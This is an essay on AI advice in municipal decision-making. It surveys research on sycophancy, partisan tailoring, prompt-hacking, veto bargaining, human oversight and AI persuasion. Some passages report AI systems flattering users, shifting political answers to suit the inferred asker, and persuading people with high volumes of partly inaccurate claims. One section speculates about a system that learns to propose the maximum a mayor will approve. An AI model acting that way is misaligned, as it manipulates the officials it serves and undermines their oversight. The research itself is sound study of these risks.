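But flattering advice can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered people and gave them more arguments for the side they already favoured, yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Making the AI more flattering weakened this effect. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted that the advice would move people further towards their initial leanings.

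These results suggest that a mayor who sincerely wants to know what to do may learn something even from a system that tries to please her. But if she wants an endorsement, she can quote the system's conclusion and ignore the arguments against it.

### Political leanings

The political leaning of a model's answers depends partly on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). When the models had no information about the asker, all six leaned left. On 500 questions that divide American voters by party, their answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time.

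When the question began "As a conservative Republican", that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14% and 43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat an anonymous asker as a researcher who expects a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models what the anonymous asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence about what happens inside a model.

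Two mayors from different parties could therefore put the same question to the same system and each receive advice that suits them. To prevent this, a clerk could submit the question without a mayor's name, party or opinion. The system could then not tailor its answer to the mayor, but it would keep its default leaning. On a partisan subject, the clerk could also run the question once with each party named and publish any difference between the answers.

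### Asking until the answer suits

The mayor can list three projects in six orders, stress gains or losses, and include or leave out her own opinion. That gives her 24 versions of the question without changing a fact or an aim. She can try them all in private, as Miller could have done off camera, and ask the most favourable one in public. Anyone who repeats her published question will probably get the same answer, which would seem to confirm that the advice was independent.

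She can do this without being dishonest. She may reword a question because the first answer seemed to miss the point, and stop when an answer seems sensible, which is likely to be when she agrees with it. She can then tell residents that an impartial system chose the sports centre.

Researchers are also tempted to adjust a prompt until it gives the result they want. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) calls this practice PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes"). In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers publish the exact prompt and analysis in advance, then run them on the next suitable model that any of several companies releases. Since that model does not exist yet, nobody can tune the prompt to it.

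They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew there was no real effect. In one, models judged whether an AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, the second of which was no lower in calories on average. The tests covered 20 models and 11 set-ups. When a set-up had produced a false result, the next model failed to repeat it in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second, or about 73% of the time on each.

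New models came out so often that a researcher would have waited about two weeks on average for the next one. A town could usually wait that long before spending $2 million, or it could use an existing system that the mayor has not tried. A new model is the stronger test, because she might have secretly tried the existing one.

However, a new model helps only when a result depends on the old model's quirks. If the mayor asks which project prevents the most injuries, every competent model will recommend the crossings. Someone else has to ask a different question to show that the mayor chose preventing injuries as the aim.

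### Taking the aims from residents

The town could ask residents what they want before the mayor writes the question. Warren County, Kentucky, tried this in early 2025 with an online consultation about the future of Bowling Green, its main city. The organisers used Polis, a program in which people post short statements and vote on one another's. Polis groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that appeal to more than one group.

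*We Asked. You answered*, the public report of the What Could BG Be? project, records 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes over 33 days, or about 131 votes per participant. Many of the statements concerned roads, public transport and the arts. Doug Gorman, the county's elected chief executive, told Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*, that redeveloping the riverfront had received more than 80% positive feedback. Roughly 5% of the county's 150,000 or so residents took part, which is a lot for a local consultation, but as with Gaitana IA, the participants chose to join.

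A month after the results came out, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* suggested going further in an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. He imagined an AI that would estimate the cost of each of about 100 popular policies and choose six to ten that fitted the budget. The next step would be a default in which "what the AI says we should do is what we're going to do". The transcript, SayIt's *Interview with Nicholas Thompson* (2025), does not label the speakers, so a reader could easily attribute the idea to Tang by mistake.

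Tang had already said that people should first be able to check an AI's summaries, as they can in Bowling Green by downloading the data and running the analysis themselves. She answered Thompson with an even more extreme step, in which personal AI proxies would deliberate for citizens. She compared this to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us, which wouldn't build our muscles.

Thompson's budget has a more practical problem, because residents can agree with a statement without giving anything up. If 80% want a new riverfront and 75% want better roads, the votes do not show which they would give up when the county can afford only one. The AI would have to decide, and its cost estimates would matter as much as the votes. With a $2 million budget, a project would be excluded if the AI estimated its cost at $2.1 million instead of $1.9 million.

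The choice of formula also affects the answer. In an example from *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), a model divided each project's usefulness score by its cost and ranked the projects by the result. A project that scored 43 and cost 20,000 came above one that scored 51 and cost 250,000. This rule favours cheap ideas. Thompson's favourite suggestion from Bowling Green, to make every drive-through give its customers ketchup, got little support, but it might come near the top because it would cost the county almost nothing.

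The votes do not set the county's budget automatically, and people still make decisions before any money is spent. Planning staff spent the winter of 2025–26 compiling local data and sorting the votes into the categories of the county's comprehensive plan, according to the *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026). They were then working with discussion groups on draft goals, which are meant to lead to a land use policy. The BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) also went before the Fiscal Court, the county's elected governing body, on 30 April 2026. Sorting the votes takes judgement too, but the planners' analysis reports areas of disagreement as well as agreement.

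Andrew Gray, a British lawyer, used Polis to write an election platform. He stood as an independent in the Selby and Ainsty by-election in July 2023 and called himself a candidate "powered by AI". On Polis, 275 people cast between 7,500 and 8,000 votes in 46 discussion groups. If each person had joined only one group, the average group would have had six members, so a few friends could have decided a pledge. Gray lost to Labour's Keir Mather and promised to give him the data. He later said the idea had confused voters, some of whom thought he was a bot.

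A smaller group with more time can weigh the trade-offs that a mass vote leaves out. Tang described how Taiwan's government sent 200,000 text messages in 2024 to ask people about fraudulent online advertisements that used deepfakes. From the thousands who volunteered, it chose a random sample of 450 that matched the population. They met online in groups of ten, heard from experts and voted on specific measures, and by her account more than 85% supported the final package. The legislature passed a law within months. Tang advises giving people a narrow, concrete question.

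The town could invite 50 residents, chosen in a similar way, to spend a Saturday discussing the values the system needs. The bus route offers 400,000 trips and the crossings prevent three injuries, so the panel could discuss whether preventing one serious injury is worth giving up about 133,000 bus trips. The residents' answer would settle the choice between those two projects. The mayor could still reject it, but she would have to say why she valued an injury differently.

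### A procedure for contested questions

A panel will not suit every decision, and someone still has to write the question afterwards. For a contested decision, the town could use the following procedure:

1. The mayor publishes her question before anyone runs it officially. She states the aim, options, constraints and period, and says whose losses count.
2. Opponents have two weeks to submit rival wordings. Each group on the council may submit one, and so may any 100 residents who sign a petition. Everyone uses the same cost and flood figures, and the town settles disputes about those figures separately.
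3. The town clerk runs every wording, with the projects in all six orders and without the mayor's name or opinion. The clerk uses the town's usual system and a second one, preferably a model released after the wordings were final.
4. The clerk publishes all the answers before the mayor decides, including those that disagree.

Testing five wordings in six orders on two systems takes 60 runs, which should cost little compared with an engineer's report. The mayor can still test drafts in private before she publishes one, but she can't control what her opponents ask.

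The clerk should report the results for each wording separately and not add them up. If eight petitions all ask how to reduce flooding, the AI will recommend the drains in most of the runs, but this would only show that people on the east side are good at organising petitions.

If the system recommends the drains under nearly every wording, the mayor can fairly say that the recommendation does not depend on how she phrased the question. If the recommendation changes with the aim, she has to tell residents which aim she chose and defend it. If it changes when she alters only the order or the tone, the recommendation is not stable, and she should not cite it as support for any project.

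This would be too much work for small, routine decisions. For road repairs, the council could approve a standard question once a year and use the full procedure only when someone wants to change it.

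## What a veto can and cannot achieve

A veto lets the mayor block a recommendation but not replace it. Its value therefore depends on what happens after she blocks one, and on how well she can tell good recommendations from bad.

### Take it or leave it

The standard model of this situation comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. One side makes all the proposals, and the other can only accept or refuse them. Their main example is a school superintendent who puts a budget to local voters. If the voters refuse it, spending falls back to a level the law sets in advance. The superintendent proposes the largest budget that will pass, and he may sincerely believe that the schools need the money.

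Suppose the town spends $0.4 million a year on buses, the mayor would like to spend $1.0 million, and the proposer wants $2.0 million. The mayor dislikes spending too much as strongly as spending too little. Existing policy is $0.6 million below her preferred level, so she will accept anything from $0.4 million to $1.6 million, which is $0.6 million above that level. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives the general rule. If existing policy is *q* and the official prefers a higher level *p*, she accepts anything from *q* to 2*p* − *q*. A proposer who knows the mayor's range will ask for $1.6 million and get it.

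The mayor is then no closer to her preferred level than before, so the proposer takes the whole gain from the change. But without her veto the subsidy would have been $2.0 million, so the veto lowered it by $0.4 million even though she never used it. Cameron and McCarty conclude that counting vetoes does not measure a veto's power, so even good figures on how often officials refuse advice would need careful interpretation.

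| Existing subsidy | Result with a veto only | Result if she can amend |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| $0.4 million | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| $0.8 million | $1.2 million | $1.0 million |
| $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |

If the town has no bus subsidy, the veto makes no difference, because the mayor is indifferent between spending $2.0 million and spending nothing, and the model assumes she says yes when indifferent. The power to amend helps her most in that case and not at all when existing policy already suits her.

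Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the same effect with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for the new one, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead to the same new bridge either way. They also propose a test using school districts in Oregon, where the fall-back budget depended on a district's finances in 1916. Districts with a low base in 1916 should spend more today, other things being equal.

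### Choosing the fall-back

A town can choose what happens after a refusal. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) proves that, in its model, a principal can achieve any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives by keeping a veto and choosing the right default. If the council set the default bus subsidy at $0.9 million, a strategic proposer could get no more than $1.1 million. To choose well, the council would have to know roughly what the mayor or residents want before anyone makes a proposal, which is easier for a bus subsidy than for a new kind of decision.

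A careless choice of fallback can strengthen the proposer. In the 1970s, Congress considered making federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could raise spending on programmes that nobody wanted to lose, since agencies could threaten legislators with having no programme at all. Similarly, a one-year trial bus subsidy is easy to reverse, but if it lapses to zero, the mayor will accept a $2.0 million subsidy rather than have none. It would be better for the subsidy to return to $0.4 million.

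### When the proposer is not bargaining

An AI system might not bargain at all. If its analysis supports a subsidy of $2.0 million, it may recommend that amount. The mayor prefers the existing $0.4 million, so she refuses and the subsidy stays the same. She likes $0.4 million as much as $1.6 million, but bus passengers get a quarter of what a shrewder proposer would have won for them.

A town could end up with a shrewd system without wanting one. A supplier might advertise how many of its recommendations clients accept, and adjust the system to raise that figure. The system could then learn from past refusals to recommend the most spending that each mayor will approve. This is speculative, but a human can already do the same thing. A transport manager who wants $2.0 million can write the list of options himself and leave out everything below $1.6 million.

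Real proposers also have to guess what an official will accept. Suppose the proposer thinks the mayor's preferred level is either $1.0 million or $0.7 million. A mayor who prefers $0.7 million would accept at most $1.0 million. The proposer can therefore ask for $1.0 million, which is sure to pass, or for $1.6 million, which the thriftier mayor would veto. By Cameron and McCarty's formula, it should ask for the higher amount if it thinks the chance of facing the thriftier mayor is below one half.

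A mayor who prefers $1.0 million therefore benefits if the proposer overestimates her thrift, because the proposal will then be exactly what she wants. When she writes her question, she can publish her aims and the value she puts on a bus trip, but she should not reveal the highest figure she would sign.

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, show that under some conditions a proposer facing a possible veto does best to let the official pick any level between existing policy and the proposer's own favourite. A budget that authorises spending "up to" $2.0 million offers this kind of choice. The official then often gets exactly what she wants. The proposer offers less choice when it is more confident that the official agrees with it.

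The town can require the system to set out the effects of every level from $0.4 million to $2.0 million in steps of $0.2 million. The mayor can then choose $1.0 million without designing a bus network herself. The council should fix the range and the steps, because the system could otherwise offer only $1.6, $1.8 and $2.0 million, which would give her little choice.

Experiments also suggest that the model overstates the proposer's power, at least among people. *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983) found that participants who controlled the agenda could bargain with a voting body but not impose their favourite option on it.

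### Asking again

The mayor can refuse a recommendation and ask for another. In the basic model, where each side knows what the other wants, this does not change the outcome. The proposer repeats its offer of $1.6 million every time, and the mayor has no better threat than she had at the start. If the proposer is unsure what she wants, a refusal can win her a better offer, and she may even refuse a plan she likes in order to seem tougher. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, find that this uncertainty can remove most of the proposer's power, though under some conditions the proposer keeps it.

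The practical question with an AI system is whether new information will change its recommendation. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory was rising but still within the legal limit, and the firm could halt production or continue and monitor the contamination. Without pressure, both models chose the more cautious or ethical option every time. Park then added an appeal to shareholders' interests, a financial crisis or a competitive threat. GPT-5 mini changed its majority recommendation in 25% of the 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7%.

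In many of these dilemmas, a firm answer may be the right one, and neither model ever changed its answer on questions of physical safety or honesty. The results also provide little evidence about bus subsidies, where no option is obviously the ethical one. But they show that the choice of supplier can determine whether a mayor gets a different answer when she explains her circumstances.

Her most effective second question is narrower. If she asks for the best bus service that $1.0 million a year can buy, and the rules let her approve the answer, she has in effect amended the plan. A council that wants to deny her that power must limit her questions too. It may have good reason to, since she could also keep asking until she gets the answer she wants.

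Sending the question back is often better than changing the plan by hand. A mayor who halves a $2.0 million bus subsidy by halving the service on every route may end up with buses too infrequent to be useful. The remaining $1.0 million might be better spent on one good route. She should have the system or a transport planner work out the effects of her version before she signs it.

### When checking pays

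So far the mayor has known what she wants and has been able to judge each proposal. A veto is harder to defend when the proposer knows much more than she does, because she may reject good advice along with bad. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that keeping a veto over a better-informed agent usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless their interests conflict sharply. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, replies that a veto is better than full delegation whenever it deters the agent from making poor proposals.

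The threat of a veto probably does little to deter an AI system, which loses nothing when the mayor refuses its advice. The case for a veto over AI advice therefore rests mainly on catching mistakes, and catching them costs money.

Suppose the system makes 200 recommendations a year, 5% of them are wrong, and each mistake costs the town $100,000 unless the reviewer catches it. Each review costs $2,000. The reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes but also refuses 4% of the sound recommendations, and each of those refusals costs the town $20,000. These numbers are invented, but a town could replace them with its own.

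| | 5% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 6 of 10 | 2.4 of 4 |
| Losses prevented | $600,000 | $240,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of refusing sound advice | $152,000 | $156,800 |
| Net result | gain of $48,000 | loss of $316,800 |

Review breaks even when about 4.6% of recommendations are wrong, but a town will rarely know its error rate that precisely. If an auditor examines 100 past recommendations and finds five mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. At 11%, the same review would gain the town $777,600 a year.

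Review is more valuable if the mayor can amend plans as well as veto them. When she vetoes a bad plan, the town keeps its existing policy, which in this example is worth $20,000 less than a sound plan. If she could replace each of the six bad plans with a sound one, the town would gain another $120,000, less the cost of working out the replacements.

A 60% catch rate may also be optimistic. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyzes data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician got 44.7% of the cases completely right alone, the AI got 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI got 39.5% while spending about a third less time on each. The paper infers from this that the clinician caught about 9.3% of the AI's mistakes. This is an illustration of the paper's method, and data on one clinician proves little. But if the town's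 reviewer had the same catch rate, reviewing everything would lose about $459,000 a year even with 5% of recommendations wrong.

Huang and colleagues mainly examine why someone might sensibly check too little. In their model, a worker weighs the chance of catching a mistake, and what catching it is worth to her, against the effort of looking. Her employer usually has more at stake than she does. Suppose a review would prevent $600,000 in losses and cost $400,000 in staff time. If the mayor counts the full cost but only half of the prevented losses, because residents will never notice the rest, she sees a benefit of $300,000 and cancels a review that would have benefited the town.

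In the model, a slight difference in a worker's ability to spot mistakes can decide whether she checks carefully or not at all. A better AI system can make results worse, because people who are poor at checking hand over work they used to do well. Time pressure and an inflated opinion of the AI also reduce checking. Rewarding visible checking helps, so the council could ask to see the reviewer's own calculations and not just her initials.

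### Rare disasters and selective review

An average error cost can hide rare mistakes that do great damage. Suppose that one recommendation in 2,000 would also cause $10 million of damage, for example by sending floodwater towards a hospital. The town would face such a recommendation about once in ten years, so the average loss without review would be $1 million a year. If review catches 60% of these mistakes too, it prevents another $600,000 of damage a year on average. Even with only 2% of ordinary recommendations wrong, review would then save the town about $283,000 a year overall, instead of losing it $316,800.

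In about nine years out of ten, though, there would be no disaster to catch, and the review would look like a waste of money. A council that judged it on one year's results would probably cut it. The reviewer may also be worse at catching a kind of disaster she has never seen, but in this example the review would still pay for itself if she caught about a third of such disasters.

The town does not have to review every recommendation with equal care. Suppose it can pick out 50 recommendations that contain 80% of the ordinary mistakes, and reviews only those. The figures below leave out the rare disasters.

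| What the town reviews | Net result, 5% wrong | Net result, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | gain of $48,000 | loss of $316,800 |
| The 50 riskiest | gain of $346,400 | gain of $54,560 |
| 50 at random | gain of $12,000 | loss of $79,200 |

Reviewing 50 recommendations at random achieves only a quarter of what reviewing all 200 would, so the improvement comes from choosing well which ones to review. Sensible grounds for review include a high price, an unfamiliar kind of decision, and disagreement between two systems. Selecting by price will catch many of the possible disasters, but not all. For example, a change to the rule for switching on flood pumps could cost nothing to adopt and still flood a hospital.

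The town should still check a few of the other 150 at random, because mistakes may start to appear where nobody is looking. Checking ten would cost $20,000. The town should also count the system's mistakes before anyone corrects them. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) warns that oversight can hide a system's decline if people base their trust in it on the corrected results. If a reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten, and the system goes from 10 mistakes a year to 20, residents will see only two bad decisions a year instead of one.

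### When the official does nothing

All of this assumes that the mayor makes a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors a system and steps in when something looks wrong. The mayor is in the loop if recommendations need approval, and on the loop if they are adopted by default. Suppose the system sincerely recommends $2.0 million for buses.

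| Rule | If she does nothing | If she studies it and acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Approval, with power to amend | $0.4 million | $1.0 million |
| Default adoption | $2.0 million | $0.4 million |
| Default adoption, with power to amend | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |

The power to amend helps a mayor only if she uses it. Under default adoption, a mayor who has all the powers in the table but is too busy to use them still gets a subsidy twice as large as she wanted.

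Even an attentive mayor will get different results under the two rules if acting takes effort. Suppose she dislikes studying a plan and preparing the paperwork as much as she dislikes being $0.2 million away from her preferred subsidy. Under approval, she will sign only plans good enough to justify that effort, so the most she will accept falls from $1.6 million to $1.4 million. Under default adoption, she will stop only plans bad enough to justify it, so she will let up to $1.8 million through. A strategic proposer therefore gains $0.4 million a year solely because the mayor has to act to refuse a plan rather than to accept it.

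Default adoption can still be the better rule for small decisions. Suppose the mayor has time for only 120 of the 200 recommendations, and 5% of the other 80 are wrong. If recommendations need the mayor's approval, those 80 lapse, and the town misses $1.52 million in benefits from sound advice while avoiding $400,000 in losses from mistakes. The town would be $1.12 million better off if they took effect unread. With these figures, adopting unread recommendations is better than letting them lapse as long as fewer than one in six is wrong. If a mistake would cost $2 million instead of $100,000, the limit is about one in 100.

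That comparison leaves out responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called *tracing*, which requires that someone understood what a system was doing and could have influenced it. The mayor could legally have stopped any of the 80 unread plans, but nobody in her office understood them.

The council can keep default adoption for small jobs such as road repairs, and it can also limit how much a recommendation can change if the mayor doesn't respond. For the bus subsidy, it could let a recommendation adopted by default change spending by at most 10% a year. If the mayor missed the deadline, the subsidy would rise from $400,000 to $440,000, and she would have to sign for the rest of the recommended increase.

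## Whether officials actually override the advice they are given

A town that relies on its mayor to approve AI recommendations also relies on her to notice when one is wrong. Studies of people using algorithms suggest that they often miss bad recommendations or object to good ones. No study seems to have tested this with elected officials deciding policy using a current AI system, so the evidence comes from police officers, civil servants, students and online volunteers.

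### The case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, proposals, court rulings and other documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another fourteen stress that officials may use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, which most people cannot do.

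Officials sometimes trust the advice too much and sometimes override it wrongly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override algorithms that assess defendants before trial, often to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

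Green thinks better training can only partly solve this. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it, and he considers judging a prediction harder than making one. That last claim seems too general, since an engineer who could not have designed the town's drains might still notice that the plan leaves out a street. It is stronger for a forecast of bus passengers, because the mayor has nothing to compare the forecast with.

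Green also objects that human oversight makes flawed systems look safe. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. He points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Human oversight can also shift blame onto subordinates. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match, their chief blamed the investigators, although he had estimated that the system's error rate was 96%.

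Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, testing volunteers first and then the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then review the evidence and decide whether the agency may use the algorithm. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

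Under his proposal, algorithms could make predictions, but humans would normally make any decision that weighs a prediction against other aims. The town's system could forecast flooding, for example, but could recommend drains over a sports centre only if research showed that such recommendations improved the mayor's decisions. A supporter of AI advice could fairly object that mayors who decide without AI don't have to pass a similar test.

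### What officials did with older systems

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Neither the 605 people in the first experiment nor the 904 in the second deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. They may have deferred too much to both, so the result doesn't show that they judged well.

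In the second experiment, participants did show *selective adherence*, meaning they followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

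Dutch police officers were also selective in an experiment with a mock crime-prediction system. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. A mayor who behaved like this would closely examine a recommendation for drains but readily approve one for a sports centre she already wanted.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which examines decisions people made when an algorithm's scores were wrong, is more encouraging. Green, who is sceptical of oversight in general, cites it as evidence that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors. The staff probably knew things about a family that the score left out, whereas a mayor reading a drainage plan may know only what is in the plan.

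Poland's job centres used to sort unemployed people into categories by computer, and Spain's VioGén rates the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Staff could change the result in both systems, but critics have complained that they seldom did.

These systems are only indirect evidence about budget decisions, because all of them dealt with individuals and none used a current language model. A mayor may have a month to consider a $2 million drainage project, while a clerk may have only minutes for each case. But the clerk can learn from hundreds of similar cases, and the mayor may face the drainage decision only once.

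### How often people follow a language model's wrong advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, discuss each one with an AI for up to five minutes, and then change their answers if they wanted to. Some participants talked to an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others to one that always argued for the wrong one.

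When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they did not learn to tell the two apart, and the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Participants therefore had little knowledge to help them resist bad advice, like a mayor who is advised on drainage but knows nothing about it. People who know a subject well may do better. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers.

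Feedback is important for learning when to trust an AI system's advice, so a mayor may be able to learn this for road repairs, where she sees the results within a year or two. Learning it for drains would be harder, because she may wait a decade for a storm that tests them. An auditor could have her practice on old decisions with known outcomes and tell her after each one whether the system was right, but skill at judging advice on road repairs might not carry over to drains.

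Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment closer to the town's situation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked 299 American Republicans and Democrats to act as mayors and divide a city's remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each person chose an allocation, discussed it with an AI and then made a final choice. Hidden instructions had made some of the AIs liberal and others conservative.

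Participants moved towards the politics of the AI they talked to, even when those politics conflicted with their own. Democrats who talked to a conservative AI cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7. Republicans who talked to a liberal AI cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect, though people who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less.

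The study used GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2024, and deliberately gave it a strong bias, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of the effect an ordinary system would have today. But the result suggests that disclosing a system's political leaning may not stop that leaning from influencing a mayor.

People still give some weight to their own views after receiving AI advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a game in which 69 participants forecast the results of municipal tasks. After seeing numerical advice from two AI systems, they kept about a third of the weight on their original forecast. If a mayor expected 60 homes to flood and both systems predicted 90, she would raise her forecast to 80 using the same weights. That change would be justified if the systems were reliable, but not if both had used the same faulty map.

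### An adviser that argues its case

If the mayor asks the system why it rejected the sports centre, it may try to persuade her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and rated it again.

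The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

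The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion correlated more closely with the total number of claims than with the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

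Developers can tell a town's AI system to advise officials instead of persuading them, which may reduce its influence on their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with an AI adviser or another human before deciding, while others got no advice. People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but the donations did not differ. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising experiment, the AI was instructed to seek donations and raised over three times as much extra money as professional canvassers. The different instructions could plausibly explain the different results, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

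A mayor cannot check 37 claims during a conversation, so the town could ask for a short written recommendation limited to perhaps a dozen claims, which her engineer could check in an afternoon. The town should not expect this to remove the AI's influence, because even the restricted version argued as well as a coached champion. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted length and speed together, so the benefit of a word limit alone is unknown.

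The AI's effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. A mayor who signs a drainage contract on the same afternoon she talks to the AI is probably near the peak of its influence, and the contract could easily outlast her support for it. A waiting period might help, but the experiment does not show how much of the effect would fade in a week or two.

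### Explanations, warnings and haste

Explanations can make an AI's bad advice more convincing, although officials often ask for them so that they can check its recommendations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares experienced tutors with online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without giving reasons, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and volunteers 75.5%. Both groups did better on the same questions without an AI suggestion.

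Adding written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions. When reasoning was the only explanation given, tutors and volunteers did not differ significantly. So a town should not assume that an experienced engineer will notice when a fluent argument is wrong.

Some kinds of explanation seem more useful than others. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises research in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or contained visible inconsistencies. A source gives the mayor something to check outside the recommendation, such as the flood records for a particular street, though she still has to open it.

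People may also choose an adviser because its reasons appeal to them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas. The most common choice, at 40%, was an adviser that appealed to the values they ranked higher but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. The study shows which adviser people wanted to consult, but it doesn't show whose advice they would follow. Even so, a mayor should be careful about trusting a system because it appeals to her values.

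Warnings have a similar problem to explanations, because they can reduce trust in good and bad advice alike. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task, but the measures generally did not help people rely on the AI only when it was right. Some participants became more confident after deciding badly.

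*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews earlier research indicating that people may rely more on a system when they are under time pressure or the task is complex. *Humans in the Loop*, a research plan from LOTI, an innovation body for London councils, says staff may lack the time, skills or clearly defined role they need to review properly, and performance targets may reward them for moving faster. LOTI says nobody knows how effective these reviewers are.

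Long use can also make people less careful. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and missed even obvious errors when those systems later went wrong. He is summarising his own research in an opinion piece, but the finding supports his proposal to test reviewers after months of use as well as on their first day.

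Asking a mayor to write down her own choice before she sees the AI's recommendation is a promising alternative to warnings. Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved how people used algorithmic advice. In Fisher and colleagues' budget experiment, the biased AI shifted participants' allocations even though they had chosen one first. Because every participant did so, the experiment cannot show whether the AI would have shifted them further otherwise. At the least, a written first choice lets residents see how much the advice changed the mayor's decision.

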